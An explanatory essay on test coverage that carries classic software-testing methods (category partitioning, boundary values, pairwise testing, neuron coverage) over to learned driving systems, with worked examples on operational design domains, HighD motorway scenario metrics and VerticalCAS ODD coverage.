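# Test coverage for systems that act in the real world: software testing methods and learned driving systems

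## What test coverage means when the inputs are specified

Test coverage is the share of a defined set of items that a set of tests has exercised. The items can be lines of a program, classes of input or kinds of situation. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, distinguishes two uses of the figure: as a stopping rule, so that testing ends once coverage reaches an agreed level, and as a measure of how thorough a set of tests is. For either use, somebody must first write down the full set of items, called the coverage domain, because its size is the denominator of the percentage.

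For ordinary software, the coverage domain comes from a specification or from the code. No specification fully covers what a self-driving car may meet on public roads, and much of the car's behaviour can come from neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather, speeds and traffic, under which its makers designed it to work. A scenario category is a kind of traffic event, such as a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. A concrete scenario is one instance of a category with every value fixed. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. For example, if the ego vehicle brakes, the gap to the car in front looks different in the next camera image.

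The methods that testers now try to carry over to driving grew up around much simpler programs, and they are easiest to follow there.

### Counting against a domain

*Test Adequacy Measurement & Enhancement* (Wong, 2012) defines coverage as k/n, where n is the number of elements in the coverage domain derived from a criterion and k is the number the tests exercise. In one example, a program reads two integers x and y, then prints their sum if x is smaller than y and their product otherwise. The program has three requirements: read the numbers, add them when appropriate, and multiply them when appropriate. A single test with x = 2 and y = 3 exercises the first two, so coverage is about 66%.

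A faulty version that always adds has only one path through the code. If the tester counts paths instead of requirements, the same single test scores 100% without revealing that the multiplication is missing. Tests can therefore fully cover one domain and still miss an obvious fault that covering a different domain would have revealed.

Sometimes the domain cannot be listed because it is infinite. Wong's program for computing x to the power y goes round a loop y times, and since y can be any non-negative integer, the number of paths has no limit. Testers usually change the criterion to count only the paths that skip the loop or go round it once. Together with the path for negative y, which leads to an error message, this gives a domain of three paths. Even a few lines of code can therefore have an infinite domain, as roads do, and the accepted remedy is to substitute a finite domain and report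 coverage of that.

### Category partitioning, with the FIND command

*The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a systematic way to derive tests from a written specification. The tester first splits the specification into functional units that can run separately. For each unit, the tester lists the parameters, which are its explicit inputs, and the environment conditions, which describe the state of the system when the unit runs. The tester then reads the specification closely for properties of these inputs and conditions that affect what the unit does. Each property is a category, which the tester divides into choices, or groups of values that should be equivalent for testing. A test frame takes at most one choice from each category, and the tester turns it into a concrete test by picking a specific value from each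 choice. *Using Formal Methods To Mechanize Category-Partition Testing* (Ammann and Offutt, 1993) states the formal requirement that the choices in a category must not overlap and must together cover the input domain.

Ostrand and Balcer's worked example is a command called FIND. The user gives a pattern and a file name, and the command prints every line of the file that contains the pattern. A pattern that contains a blank must be enclosed in quotation marks, and a quotation mark inthe pattern must be doubled. Ostrand and Balcer derive seven categories from the one-page specification. The last category refers to a target line, which is a line that contains the pattern.

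| Category | Choices | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern size | empty; single character; many characters; longer than any line in the file | 4 |
| Quoting | quoted; not quoted; improperly quoted | 3 |
| Embedded blanks | none; one; several | 3 |
| Embedded quotes | none; one; several | 3 |
| File name | good; no file with this name; omitted | 3 |
| Occurrences of the pattern in the file | none; exactly one; more than one | 3 |
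| Occurrences on a target line | one; more than one | 2 |

Without restrictions, the number of frames is the product of the right-hand column, 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,944. Many of these are nonsense, such as a frame that combines an empty pattern with several blanks inside the pattern. The tester therefore adds constraints so that the generating tool combines certain choices only with certain others, which reduces the count to 678. An empty pattern gives 3 of these frames, because only the file name can still vary. A non-empty pattern gives the other 3 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 675, from 3 sizes, 5 workable combinations of quoting and blanks (only a properly quoted pattern may contain blanks), 3 options for embedded quotes, 3 for the file name and 5 for occurrences.

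Even the 678 frames include impossible ones. The constraints on the last two categories are a little too loose, so 135 frames require the pattern to occur exactly once in the file and more than once on a single line. An element that no input can reach inflates the denominator of any coverage percentage. Wong points out that no algorithm can decide in general which elements are infeasible, so the tester usually has to decide.

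Two further kinds of marking shorten the list, and both depend on judgement. Ostrand and Balcer mark four choices as errors: a pattern longer than any line, improper quoting, a file that does not exist and an omitted file name. Each should produce the same error whatever the other inputs are, so each gets only one frame, and the total drops to 125. They then mark three choices as needing only a single test (several embedded quotes, no occurrence in the file, more than one occurrence on a line), which reduces the total to 40.

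A tester who runs these 40 tests can report 100% coverage, but the same tests cover about 6% of the 678 constrained frames and about 2% of the original 1,944. All three figures are correct. The 100% figure depends on the tester's judgment, expressed in the markings, about which combinations are worth testing. Ostrand and Balcer describe the single-test marking as a balance between completeness and the limits of time and staff.

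Ammann and Offutt offer a more mechanical way to limit the number of test frames. The tester picks a normal choice in every category, combines these into one base frame, and then varies one category at a time. The number of frames is the total number of choices, minus the number of categories, plus one. For FIND that is 21 − 7 + 1 = 15. If a combination is infeasible, the tester changes another choice until the frame works. The drawback is that, apart from these changes, no frame departs from the normal case in two ways at once.

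Ostrand and Balcer describe the method's use on a version-management system of about 35,000 Ada statements. The team wrote test specifications for 91 procedures, produced 1,022 test cases and found 39 bugs. A separate testing group then examined the system and reported 61 further problems, 19 of which it classed as implementation faults. The tests therefore caught roughly two thirds of the 58 faults that the two groups found between them. No comparison team used another method, so the 39 bugs are hard to interpret as a success rate. The 19 later faults do show that a team can run every frame on its list and still leave faults in the code.

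### Boundaries and combinations

Any value within a choice is supposed to work equally well as a test. But programmers make many of their mistakes at the edges, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most", so boundary value analysis places tests there. Hamburg and Roman (2025) explain the version taught in a widely used certification scheme for testers in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*. Their example is a registration form that accepts a login of 6 to 15 characters. The lengths fall into three classes: 0 to 5 is too short, 6 to 15 is valid, and 16 or more is too long. The simpler form tests the smallest and largest value of each class, which gives lengths 0, 5, 6, 15 and 16 (the top class has no largest value). A stricter form also tests the values on either side of these, which adds 1, 4, 7, 14 and 17.

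Hamburg and Roman check how well this detects errors in the condition for a short login, which can correctly be written as "length < 6" or "length ≤ 5". Replacing either operator with one of the other five comparison operators gives ten wrong versions in total. Testing lengths 5 and 6 exposes eight of them. The other two, "length = 5" and "length ≠ 6", give the right answers at both lengths. Testing length 4 exposes the first, and testing length 7 exposes the second.

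The technique needs the program's output to change visibly at the border. If a bank charges 1% of a trade, with a minimum of €1, the specification has a border at €100, but the fee for trades of €100.00 and €100.01 is €1.00 after rounding, whichever rule the program applied. Hamburg and Roman add a middle class, from €99.50 to €100.49, where the two rules give the same fee, and test just outside it. They also explain that the basic technique requires values that have an order, and that for a continuous quantity such as speed, the tester has to choose a level of precision to define the next value. When behaviour depends on several variables together, the syllabus version is not readily applicable, and testers need an extension called domain analysis.

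Some faults appear only when two or more conditions hold at once. Pairwise testing therefore requires that every pair of choices from different categories appear together in at least one test. For FIND, ignoring the constraints, that takes at least 12 tests, because each of the four pattern sizes must be paired with each of three choices from another category. The same idea extends to larger combinations, and a table of tests that contains every combination of t values is called a covering array. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards institute NIST, reports that one or two factors were usually enough to trigger the failures its researchers studied, and that no failure involved more than six. This is the empirical case for stopping at a small t. For a web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused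 about 40% of failures, two values caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. NIST recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but acknowledges that this does not guarantee finding every defect. The pattern was observed in conventional programs with named parameters, and a covering array includes only the parameters and values that the tester thought to list.

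### Code coverage and neural networks

Code coverage takes its domain from the program, whereas the methods so far take theirs from the specification. Statement coverage is the percentage of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the percentage of branches they execute, where a branch is one of the ways execution can go at a decision point. Branch coverage is more demanding. For example, if a program has one statement that runs only when a condition holds, a single test that meets the condition executes every statement but doesn't test the branch that skips the conditional one.

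Either figure is most useful when it is below 100%, because testers can then aim the next test at a statement that no test has reached. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* recommends using such criteria this way in practice. The approach works because different inputs send an ordinary program down different paths.

Different inputs to a neural network mostly run the same code. In its basic form, a network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple function applied to every number in the result. The program performs the same operations on different numbers whether the image shows a child in the road or an empty street. *TensorFuzz* (2018) notes that many inputs therefore run the same lines and take the same branches, while the output varies in ways a tester would care about. In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten randomly picked inputs were enough for 100%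 line coverage of the code for every network tested. A report of full branch coverage for a driving system is still some evidence about the conventional code around the network, such as the routines that read sensors and pass messages, but it is almost no evidence about the learned part.

An obvious fix is to measure coverage inside the network instead of in the code. Neuron coverage counts a neuron (one of the numbers computed in a layer) as exercised once its output exceeds a threshold for at least one input. With a threshold of 0.75, the ten inputs in *DeepXplore* that had covered all the code never covered more than 34% of the neurons, which left room to distinguish them from a more thorough test set. That room can disappear on other networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes a small digit-recognition network, LeNet-1, on which two test inputs reached 100%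 neuron coverage because most inputs activated all the neurons. The measure evidently depends heavily on the network and on what counts as active. Researchers have kept proposing refinements, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still introduces them by analogy with statement coverage, on the reasoning that tests are more likely to find a problem if they reach more of the structure. The analogy is weak because somebody wrote each executed statement for a purpose, whereas an active neuron has no agreed meaning on its own. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also warns that activating a neuron once or a few times may leave much of its behaviour untested.

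### What the classic methods assume

Put together, these techniques rest on six assumptions:

1. A tester can read the relevant variables from a specification.
2. The choices exhaust the values that each variable can take.
3. All members of a class behave alike, so one test can stand for the class.
4. The tester knows where the borders between classes lie, and the values have an order.
5. Someone can check whether the output is right.
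6. Tests do not affect one another.

Reading variables from a specification is harder than it sounds. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2004) observe in *On the Identification of Categories and Choices for Specification-Based Test Case Generation* that testers had no systematic way to do this for informal documents, so they worked ad hoc. The paper defines two gaps that result. A missing category is a factor that affects the program's behaviour but is not on the tester's list. A missing choice is a set of valid values that none of the listed choices contains. In both cases the tool never generates some of the frames, so testing misses faults that only those frames would trigger. The coverage percentage does not reveal these gaps, because the missing items are left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

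The assumption that a program treats all inputs in a class alike is called the uniformity hypothesis. *Testing data types implementations from algebraic specifications* (2008) formally defines it as the assumption that if the program passes any one test in the class, it passes all of them. Ostrand and Balcer cite earlier work by Weyuker and Ostrand, which showed that one correct result, together with a demonstration that the class is uniform, proves the program correct for the whole class. Such a demonstration is generally unavailable, so testers rely on uniformity being plausible. For FIND it is highly plausible, because a programmer has no reason to treat a pattern of seven letters differently from one of eight.

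Car makers have long relied on the same reasoning for conventional embedded software, dividing inputs such as speed, road condition and visibility into ranges and testing one value from each. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) proposes a similar hypothesis for systems that use machine learning. But nobody wrote the rules inside a neural network, so the argument from what a programmer would plausibly do doesn't apply. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error, as counterexamples to the assumption that similar inputs pass or fail together.

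Checking the output requires a test oracle, a rule or procedure for deciding whether a run passed. For FIND, the oracle is a person or a script that compares the printed lines with the expected ones. As Zhu and colleagues point out, measuring adequacy does not depend on whether the outputs were correct, so a suite with a useless oracle can have coverage as high as one with a good oracle.

One test can affect the result of the next, even in a very small program. Wong describes a program that computes either a power or a factorial. When it computes 2³ and then 4!, it correctly prints 8 and 24. In the reverse order, it prints 24 and then 192 instead of 8, because a variable still holds the earlier result. Ostrand and Balcer consider it safer to set up the environment afresh for every test, which works when the tester controls the whole environment.

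### Which part of the difference is one of degree

An input contract states which inputs a program must accept, which it may reject and what it must do with each. Contracts for conventional software have also been incomplete, so the difference from driving is not simply that one has a contract and the other does not. Ostrand and Balcer name three properties of the file that could affect FIND but that its specification omits: the type of file (text, binary, executable), whether the pattern overlaps itself in a line, and whether it extends across more than one line. They leave these out to keep the example short. With three file types and a yes or no for each of the other two properties, the unrestricted count would rise from 1,944 to 23,328. Advocates of explicit contracts did not insist on completeness either. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction to Design by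 Contract, accepts specifications that are "not necessarily exhaustive".

Testers of FIND and testers of driving systems both work from incomplete lists of properties. The list for FIND omits only a few, while the list for a driving system omits many more, but testers can add to either list when a failure shows them a property they missed.

A contract in this sense has two parties, a routine and the software that calls it. Eiffel Software's example is a routine that inserts an entry into a table. The caller must make sure that the table has room and that the key is not empty; otherwise, the routine has no obligation to insert the entry. When a routine cannot fulfil its contract, it may restore a consistent state, stop and report failure to its caller. The company's tutorial applies contracts only between software modules, not between a module and a human or an external device. Gotshalks,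 in lecture slides on the method, gives the example of a routine that requires the user to press a numeric key. This requirement is wishful thinking, since people can press any key. He proposes an input subsystem that turns unreliable messages from the world into reliable ones, so that contracts can hold between the modules behind it.

FIND can use that remedy. If the file does not exist, the command prints a message and ends without causing harm. A driving system cannot respond to a mattress in the lane by returning an error to a caller. At 100 km/h, the ego vehicle travels about 28 metres for every second it takes to decide that the scene is outside its design. Whatever it does next, such as braking, pulling over or handing control to a person, is a manoeuvre whose safety depends on that same scene. Rejected inputs therefore stay in the coverage domain, whereas FIND needs only one test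 for each kind of error. The input subsystem does not solve the problem either, because in a car the part that turns raw sensor data into reliable statements about the road is often itself a learned network. An ODD can act as a substitute contract by restricting where and when the car sets out, but it does not bind other road users.

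## Describing the driving world as categories and choices

Ostrand and Balcer could take most of FIND's categories from a one-page specification. Testers of a driving system usually start from the ODD, which the maker writes, and break it down until it resembles a list of categories and choices. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), is the international standard for writing an ODD. It sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery elements are fixed things such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the ego vehicle.

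Each heading branches further. Scenery includes the drivable area, which has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, an edge and a surface. The standard lists eight types, among them motorways, slip roads and parking spaces, so drivable area type is a category with eight choices. Some attributes depend on others, much as quoting and blanks did in FIND. In one of ISO's examples, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Writers of an ODD may add attributes but must state an objective way to measure each one.

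A second scheme, from the PEGASUS research project, divides the same world into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary modifications such as roadworks, moving objects, environmental conditions, and digital information. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted structured ODD model for scenario-based testing. It overlaps heavily with the ISO scheme but groups some things differently. For instance, ISO puts data connections with the weather, while PEGASUS gives digital information its own layer. A companion standard, ISO 34504, lists tags that testers attach to scenarios so that they can search and count them.

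An ODD describes conditions but not events. To create a test, the tester combines one set of conditions with a task for the ego vehicle and a course of action for the other road users, then adds detail in steps. A scenario category, such as a cut-in, is a description in words. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres when the other car moves in. A concrete scenario picks one value from each range. In category partitioning terms, the tester divides each range into choices, a combination of choices is a test frame, and the concrete scenario is the test.

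### Why an ODD is weaker than an input contract

An ODD mostly supplies one part of an input contract, the list of inputs to accept. Shinde and colleagues, who work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, point out that an ODD specifies where a system may operate but not what the system must be able to do there. They propose an illustrative list of 21 behaviours, such as lane changes, unprotected left turns and docking at a depot, with conditions and pass criteria for each. One example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. Measuring coverage of the ODD alone can leave gaps in behaviour unnoticed, because a car that drives straight ahead on a rainy night exercises "rain" and "night" even if it has never changed lanes in either.

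ISO also lets the manufacturer decide where the ODD ends, and gives the example of a limit of two minutes of heavy rain. A narrower ODD has fewer items to cover, which makes 100% coverage easier to reach. That is fine if the car really does stay on dry motorways, but coverage percentages from two manufacturers can't be compared without first comparing their ODDs.

The same ODD can define a larger or smaller domain depending on how the reader treats whatever it leaves out. Under the ISO standard, a writer who includes a general attribute also includes everything beneath it. An ODD that lists "rainfall" therefore includes cloudbursts, and a maker whose system can handle only light rain (under 2.5 mm an hour) should specify that limit. Naming a zone, such as a city district, includes everything inside it that the writer does not explicitly exclude. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design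 Domain* (2025) describes two modes in ASAM OpenODD, a format for machine-readable ODDs. Anything unspecified is outside the ODD in restrictive mode and inside it in permissive mode, so a short ODD in permissive mode has a very large denominator.

ISO calls the conditions in the place of deployment the target operational domain, and the conditions around the car at a given moment the current operational domain. ISO says the ODD should ideally contain the target domain, but accepts that in practice no ODD will be exhaustive enough to do so. Suppose a company excludes snow from its ODD and then deploys its cars in a city with ten snowy days a year. Its tests can cover 100% of the ODD without including any snow, but the company still needs a plan for those ten days.

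Under the standard, the car should compare current conditions with its ODD and forecast an exit early enough to use a fallback. It can ask a person to take over, continue in a more limited mode, or carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre". All of these depend on the car recognising that it is leaving its ODD. In Eiffel Software's table example, the caller can check exactly whether a key is empty, but a car has to estimate rainfall or road type from sensor data. If it wrongly estimates that it is still within its ODD, it carries on driving with no fallback. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* holds that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is incomplete until the maker has ensured that the system will not exit its ODD, and offers four generic strategies for this. A maker could plausibly ensure this for conditions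 that change slowly or that a map records, like rain or road type, but it is much harder to see how anyone could do so for sudden events, like a mattress falling off the lorry in front.

For these reasons, ISO calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including attempts to switch the system on where it should not activate. A coverage figure that counts only conditions inside the ODD leaves out the tests that cross the boundary and those outside it.

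### Ten categories of five choices

Suppose a tester chooses ten categories: road type, lane layout, road surface, weather, light, traffic density, ego speed, type of traffic event, type of the other road user, and the gap to that road user. If each has five choices, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible frames. At one minute of simulated driving per frame, a single computer running in real time would need more than 18 years. A thousand computers would finish within a week. But ten categories is a short list compared with the ISO taxonomy, and twenty categories of five choices would give about 95 trillion frames. Shinde and colleagues cite work by Amersbach and Winner, who found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for a statistical argument and the number that testers can feasibly compute.

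Pairwise testing leaves far fewer combinations to cover. Ten categories with five choices each form 45 pairs of categories, and each pair of categories has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of choices, so there are 1,125 pairs of choices to cover. The same calculation works for combinations of any size.

| Size of combination | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single choices | 50 | 5 |
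| Pairs | 1,125 | 25 |
| Triples | 15,000 | 125 |
| Four at a time | 131,250 | 625 |
| Six at a time | 3,281,250 | 15,625 |
| All ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The right-hand column is a lower bound. Any two categories have 25 combinations of choices, and each test can contain only one of them, so covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests. With ten categories, each test contains 45 of the 1,125 possible pairs, so 25 tests would be enough only if no pair appeared twice. Such an arrangement exists for at most six categories of five choices, so with ten the tester needs somewhat more than 25 tests.

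The next row of the table shows how many three-way combinations a pairwise suite can miss. Each test contains 120 three-way combinations, so even a generous pairwise suite of 50 tests can cover at most 6,000 of the 15,000, leaving out at least 60%. For example, a pairwise suite includes a low sun with a wet road, a wet road with a cyclist, and a low sun with a cyclist, but it may omit all three together, when glare off the road makes the cyclist hard to see. A camera image blends all ten categories into one set of pixels, so this risk may be less acceptable here than NIST's findings on conventional programs would suggest. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors, which would take at least 625 tests for four and 15,625 for six.

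Combinatorial suites also don't reflect how often conditions occur. If snow is one of five weather choices, a balanced pairwise suite has snow in about a fifth of its tests, whether the car will drive in Oslo or Seville. This matters a great deal if someone reads the pass rate as an estimate of how the system will perform on the road, but not if the purpose is to find faults. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem with an image classifier that recognises cats correctly 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, it is 90.7%.

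Wiesbrock's remedy, developed for obstacle detection on railways, is to add probabilities to the description of the ODD. The engineer specifies how often each choice occurs and how some choices depend on others (it is warmer in summer than in winter), and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can then draw test cases in realistic proportions. Wiesbrock also uses a form of the uniformity hypothesis to decide when to stop splitting choices into smaller ones. The method requires somebody to know the frequencies, and a sample in realistic proportions contains very few rare cases, so it can complement but not replace a suite designed to cover unusual combinations.

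### Values within a choice

Many of the quantities in a traffic scenario are continuous, and dividing them into choices groups different situations together. A cut-in, for example, might have two parameters, the gap when the other car moves in and the closing speed (how much faster the ego vehicle is going). One frame might combine a gap of 10 to 20 metres with a closing speed of 5 to 10 metres per second. If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle reacts instantly, the deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the gap. At the mild end of the frame (20 metres, 5 m/s), that is about 0.6 m/s², which passengers would barely notice. At the severe end (10 metres, 10 m/s), it is 5 m/s², which is hard braking.

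A test at 18 metres and 6 m/s requires braking at 1 m/s². It marks the frame as covered and adds the same amount to the coverage figure as a test at the severe end. Halving the distance and speed ranges turns this frame into four, but the hardest of the four still runs from about 1.9 to 5 m/s². Halving the ranges of all ten parameters would produce 1,024 times as many frames.

A choice such as "light rain" that is fixed for a whole run also leaves out how long the rain lasts. The tester has to add a category for duration before any test can exercise ISO's limit of two minutes of heavy rain.

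### Scoring recorded motorway traffic

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, applied this kind of description to real traffic and worked out what percentage it gave. Testers often build their scenarios from recorded driving, and the paper asks two questions about such a collection: whether the scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the ODD, and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. The metrics thus score a collection of raw material for tests. No automated vehicle took part in the experiment.

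Tag-based coverage addresses the ODD question. The tester chooses a set of scenario categories, a set of tags that represent the ODD, and a target number n of scenarios for every combination of the two. The score is

tag-based coverage = (1 / (n × T × K)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C))

where T is the number of tags, K is the number of categories, N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and the sum runs over every tag and every category. The minimum caps each cell of the table at n, so a surplus of ordinary car-following cannot make up for a lack of merging.

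The recordings came from HighD, a data set of drone video covering more than 40,000 km of driving at six locations on German motorways. de Gelder and colleagues treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle and assumed that it could see others within 100 metres. This gave 109,986 small data sets, from which software extracted 237,497 scenarios in ten categories. The most common category, following a vehicle that cruises at a steady speed, has 102,308 scenarios, and the rarest, merging into an occupied lane, has 819. Because every vehicle serves as the ego vehicle, one overtaking manoeuvre can produce two scenarios, one from each driver's position.

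The 18 tags describe whether the surrounding vehicles are cars or trucks, where they are relative to the ego vehicle, whether they are much slower or faster, and what they are doing. That makes 180 cells. The smallest cell contains 12 scenarios, so with a target of 10 the score is 100%.

With a target of 100, nine of the 180 cells fall short. The other 171 contribute 100 each and the nine contribute 288 in total, so the score is 17,388 / 18,000, or about 0.966. The table below covers three of the ten categories and four of the 18 tags, and shows all nine cells in bold.

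| What another vehicle is doing | Vehicle ahead leaves the lane | Ego changes lane with a vehicle behind | Ego merges into an occupied lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the ego vehicle, left lane | 205 | **40** | **17** |
| Beside the ego vehicle, right lane | **95** | **44** | **20** |
| Changing lane to the left | 2,101 | **32** | **13** |
| Changing lane to the right | 1,073 | **12** | **15** |

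Eight of the nine are cases where the ego vehicle changes lane while another vehicle is alongside or is also changing lane. These are among the situations a safety assessor would most want to examine, but the assessor can't tell from a score of 0.966 that they are the thinly covered ones. The emptiest cell has only 12% of its target. Anyone who receives such a score should ask for the table behind it, or at least the value of the lowest cell.

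None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or the road itself, so the perfect score at a target of 10 doesn't depend on whether it ever rained during the recordings. If it never did, adding a tag for rain would create ten empty cells and lower the score from 1 to 18/19, or about 0.947, with no change in the data.

### One more category

The other metrics measure how much of the recordings the scenario categories account for. Time-based coverage is

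time-based coverage = (1 / (n × I)) × Σ min(n, M(t))

where I is the number of time instants in the data and M(t) is the number of scenarios in progress at instant t. With n = 1, this is simply the share of instants that belong to at least one scenario. For the motorway data it was about 75%.

The missing quarter consisted of moments when no other vehicle was doing any of the things in the ten definitions, or when there was no other vehicle. De Gelder and colleagues report that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the score to 100% with the same driving data. They add that very general categories can achieve the same thing. If the list consists of "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", every instant belongs to a scenario, but the scenarios may contain nothing useful about what the other vehicles did.

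The extra category also affects tag-based coverage. One of the 18 tags means that a vehicle is ahead in the same lane, so no scenario without a leading vehicle can have it. The table would grow to 198 cells, one of them impossible to fill, and the best possible score would be 197/198. This is the problem of infeasible items that Wong described for ordinary programs, and here it comes from a category that a tester would have good reason to add. More generally, de Gelder and colleagues warn that it is difficult to score high on both kinds of metric, because accounting for everything in the recordings tends to require rare categories, and it is hard to find scenarios with every tag in a rare category.

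Actor-based coverage counts road users instead of moments. The tester decides which road users are relevant, for example every vehicle that comes within a certain distance, and the metric is the share of these that are main actors in at least one scenario. A stricter version, actor-over-time coverage, takes the fraction of its relevant time that each relevant vehicle spends as a main actor in a scenario, and averages these fractions. A car that stays close to the ego vehicle for ten seconds but is a main actor for only two of them counts as 1 in the simpler metric and 0.2 in the stricter one.

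On the motorway data, actor-based coverage was 100% when only vehicles in the ego vehicle's own lane and no more than 10 metres ahead counted as relevant. It dropped substantially when the researchers widened the area to the neighbouring lanes or extended it to the rear, and vehicles two lanes away were never main actors in any category. Before calculating coverage, the tester has to make a judgement about driving, such as whether a car two lanes away matters.

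Errors in detecting scenarios can distort these figures. Coverage rises if the software detects cut-ins that never happened, because more instants and vehicles then appear to belong to a scenario, and falls if it misses real ones.

### Coverage and completeness

A scenario can count towards coverage while lacking details that a tester needs. de Gelder and colleagues therefore separate coverage from completeness, meaning whether any information is missing. They ask whether the driving data contain all relevant details of the ODD, and whether the scenarios describe all relevant details in the data. If a sensor failed to record the paths of some vehicles during a cut-in, the cut-in would still fill its cell in the table, but a simulation built from it would lack those vehicles.

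TNO, the research organisation where all three work, took this further with partners in a review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). It describes coverage as breadth and completeness as depth. The details a scenario needs depend on the system under test. For example, a scenario has to record the colour of cars only if the system responds differently to different colours. With a learned system, people may not know in advance whether it does. The review found less work on completeness than on any of the other five kinds of metric it examined. The 2024 paper had left a numerical measure for future research. A scenario file can pass a format check and still describe two cars driving through each other.

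Industries use these terms differently. European aviation guidance uses "completeness" for the requirement that tests examine every part of the ODD, which is close to what de Gelder and colleagues call "coverage".

### Later measures of ODD coverage

"ODD coverage" now refers to several quantities. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines an ODD Coverage Score for tools that generate scenarios. Assessors mark a tool from 0.10 to 1.00 on six aspects, including road types, vulnerable road users (such as pedestrians and cyclists) and regional traffic rules, and the score is 100 times the average. A tool with the lowest mark for vulnerable road users and full marks elsewhere would score 85. The score rates a tool's range of features, not how many situations anyone has tested. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) applies de Gelder and colleagues'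 ODD question to training data, and proposes measuring how many kinds of road context appear in the data a route planner learned from.

Other methods use the values of scenario parameters directly. The 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues describes a method that divides the ODD into logical scenarios, which are assumed to cover it fully, and calculates coverage from the values tested for each continuous parameter. The method uses the parameters' statistical distributions and groups similar values, so that testers need fewer scenarios. But it measures coverage of each parameter separately. Counted this way, five well-chosen tests would fully cover the ten-category example above, because they are enough to use every choice once.

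In a second method from the review, each scenario fills a small ellipsoid in the space of parameter values, and coverage is the volume that all the ellipsoids fill together, divided by the volume they could eventually fill. Nobody knows that final volume, so the method estimates it by fitting a standard growth curve to the volume filled so far. Because the curve never reaches its limit, 100% coverage would take an infinite amount of data. The review contrasts this with metrics that a tester can realistically bring to 100%, which was a goal of an earlier proposal called situation coverage.

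Counting every combination of values is the most demanding option. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried it in aviation, where the regulator EASA expects evidence that tests cover the whole ODD. Their example is VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter: the altitude difference in 100 bins, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft in 32 bins each, the time to closest approach in 60 bins, and the previous advice, which has nine values. Together they give 55,296,000 cells.

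The researchers then reduced the domain by merging the nine values of the previous advice into one, because that advice does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They also merged the values of the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft always flew level in their scenarios. This left 192,000 cells. Next they removed cells they judged unable to lead to a conflict. For example, with 10 seconds left, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers at most about 533 feet, so it cannot get within 100 feet of one that is 1,000 feet above it. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

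They checked 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data against the result. The first row of the table is an upper limit derived from their figures, since each of the 6,455 covered cells could correspond to at most nine cells in the full domain.

| Domain | Cells | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | at most 58,095 | at most 0.11% |
| Three variables | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
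| Three variables, possible conflicts only | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The same data give three different percentages. None is high, which the researchers expected because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. Removing the cells for encounters that the researchers considered harmless lowered coverage from 3.36% to 2.62%. They included 4,454 of the 6,455 covered cells, so more than two thirds of the variety in the old data lay in such encounters. The method also lists the empty cells, which testers can turn into new scenarios, and this list is more useful for planning tests than any of the percentages.

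Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a single data point fills a cell, whether or not the system behaved correctly there. As in the cut-in example, large bins leave gaps unexplored, while small ones make the number of cells unmanageable. They recommend finer bins where a variable has more influence on safety, although their case study kept all bins of a variable the same size.

Unlike Wiesbrock, they want every remaining combination covered, however unlikely, and would drop improbable ones only if the certification authority agreed. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) argues that EASA requires both completeness and representativeness, and that no comprehensive process in the literature yet delivers both. Testing for completeness covers every cell to find regions that nobody has examined, while testing for representativeness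 samples in realistic proportions to estimate how often the system will fail in service.

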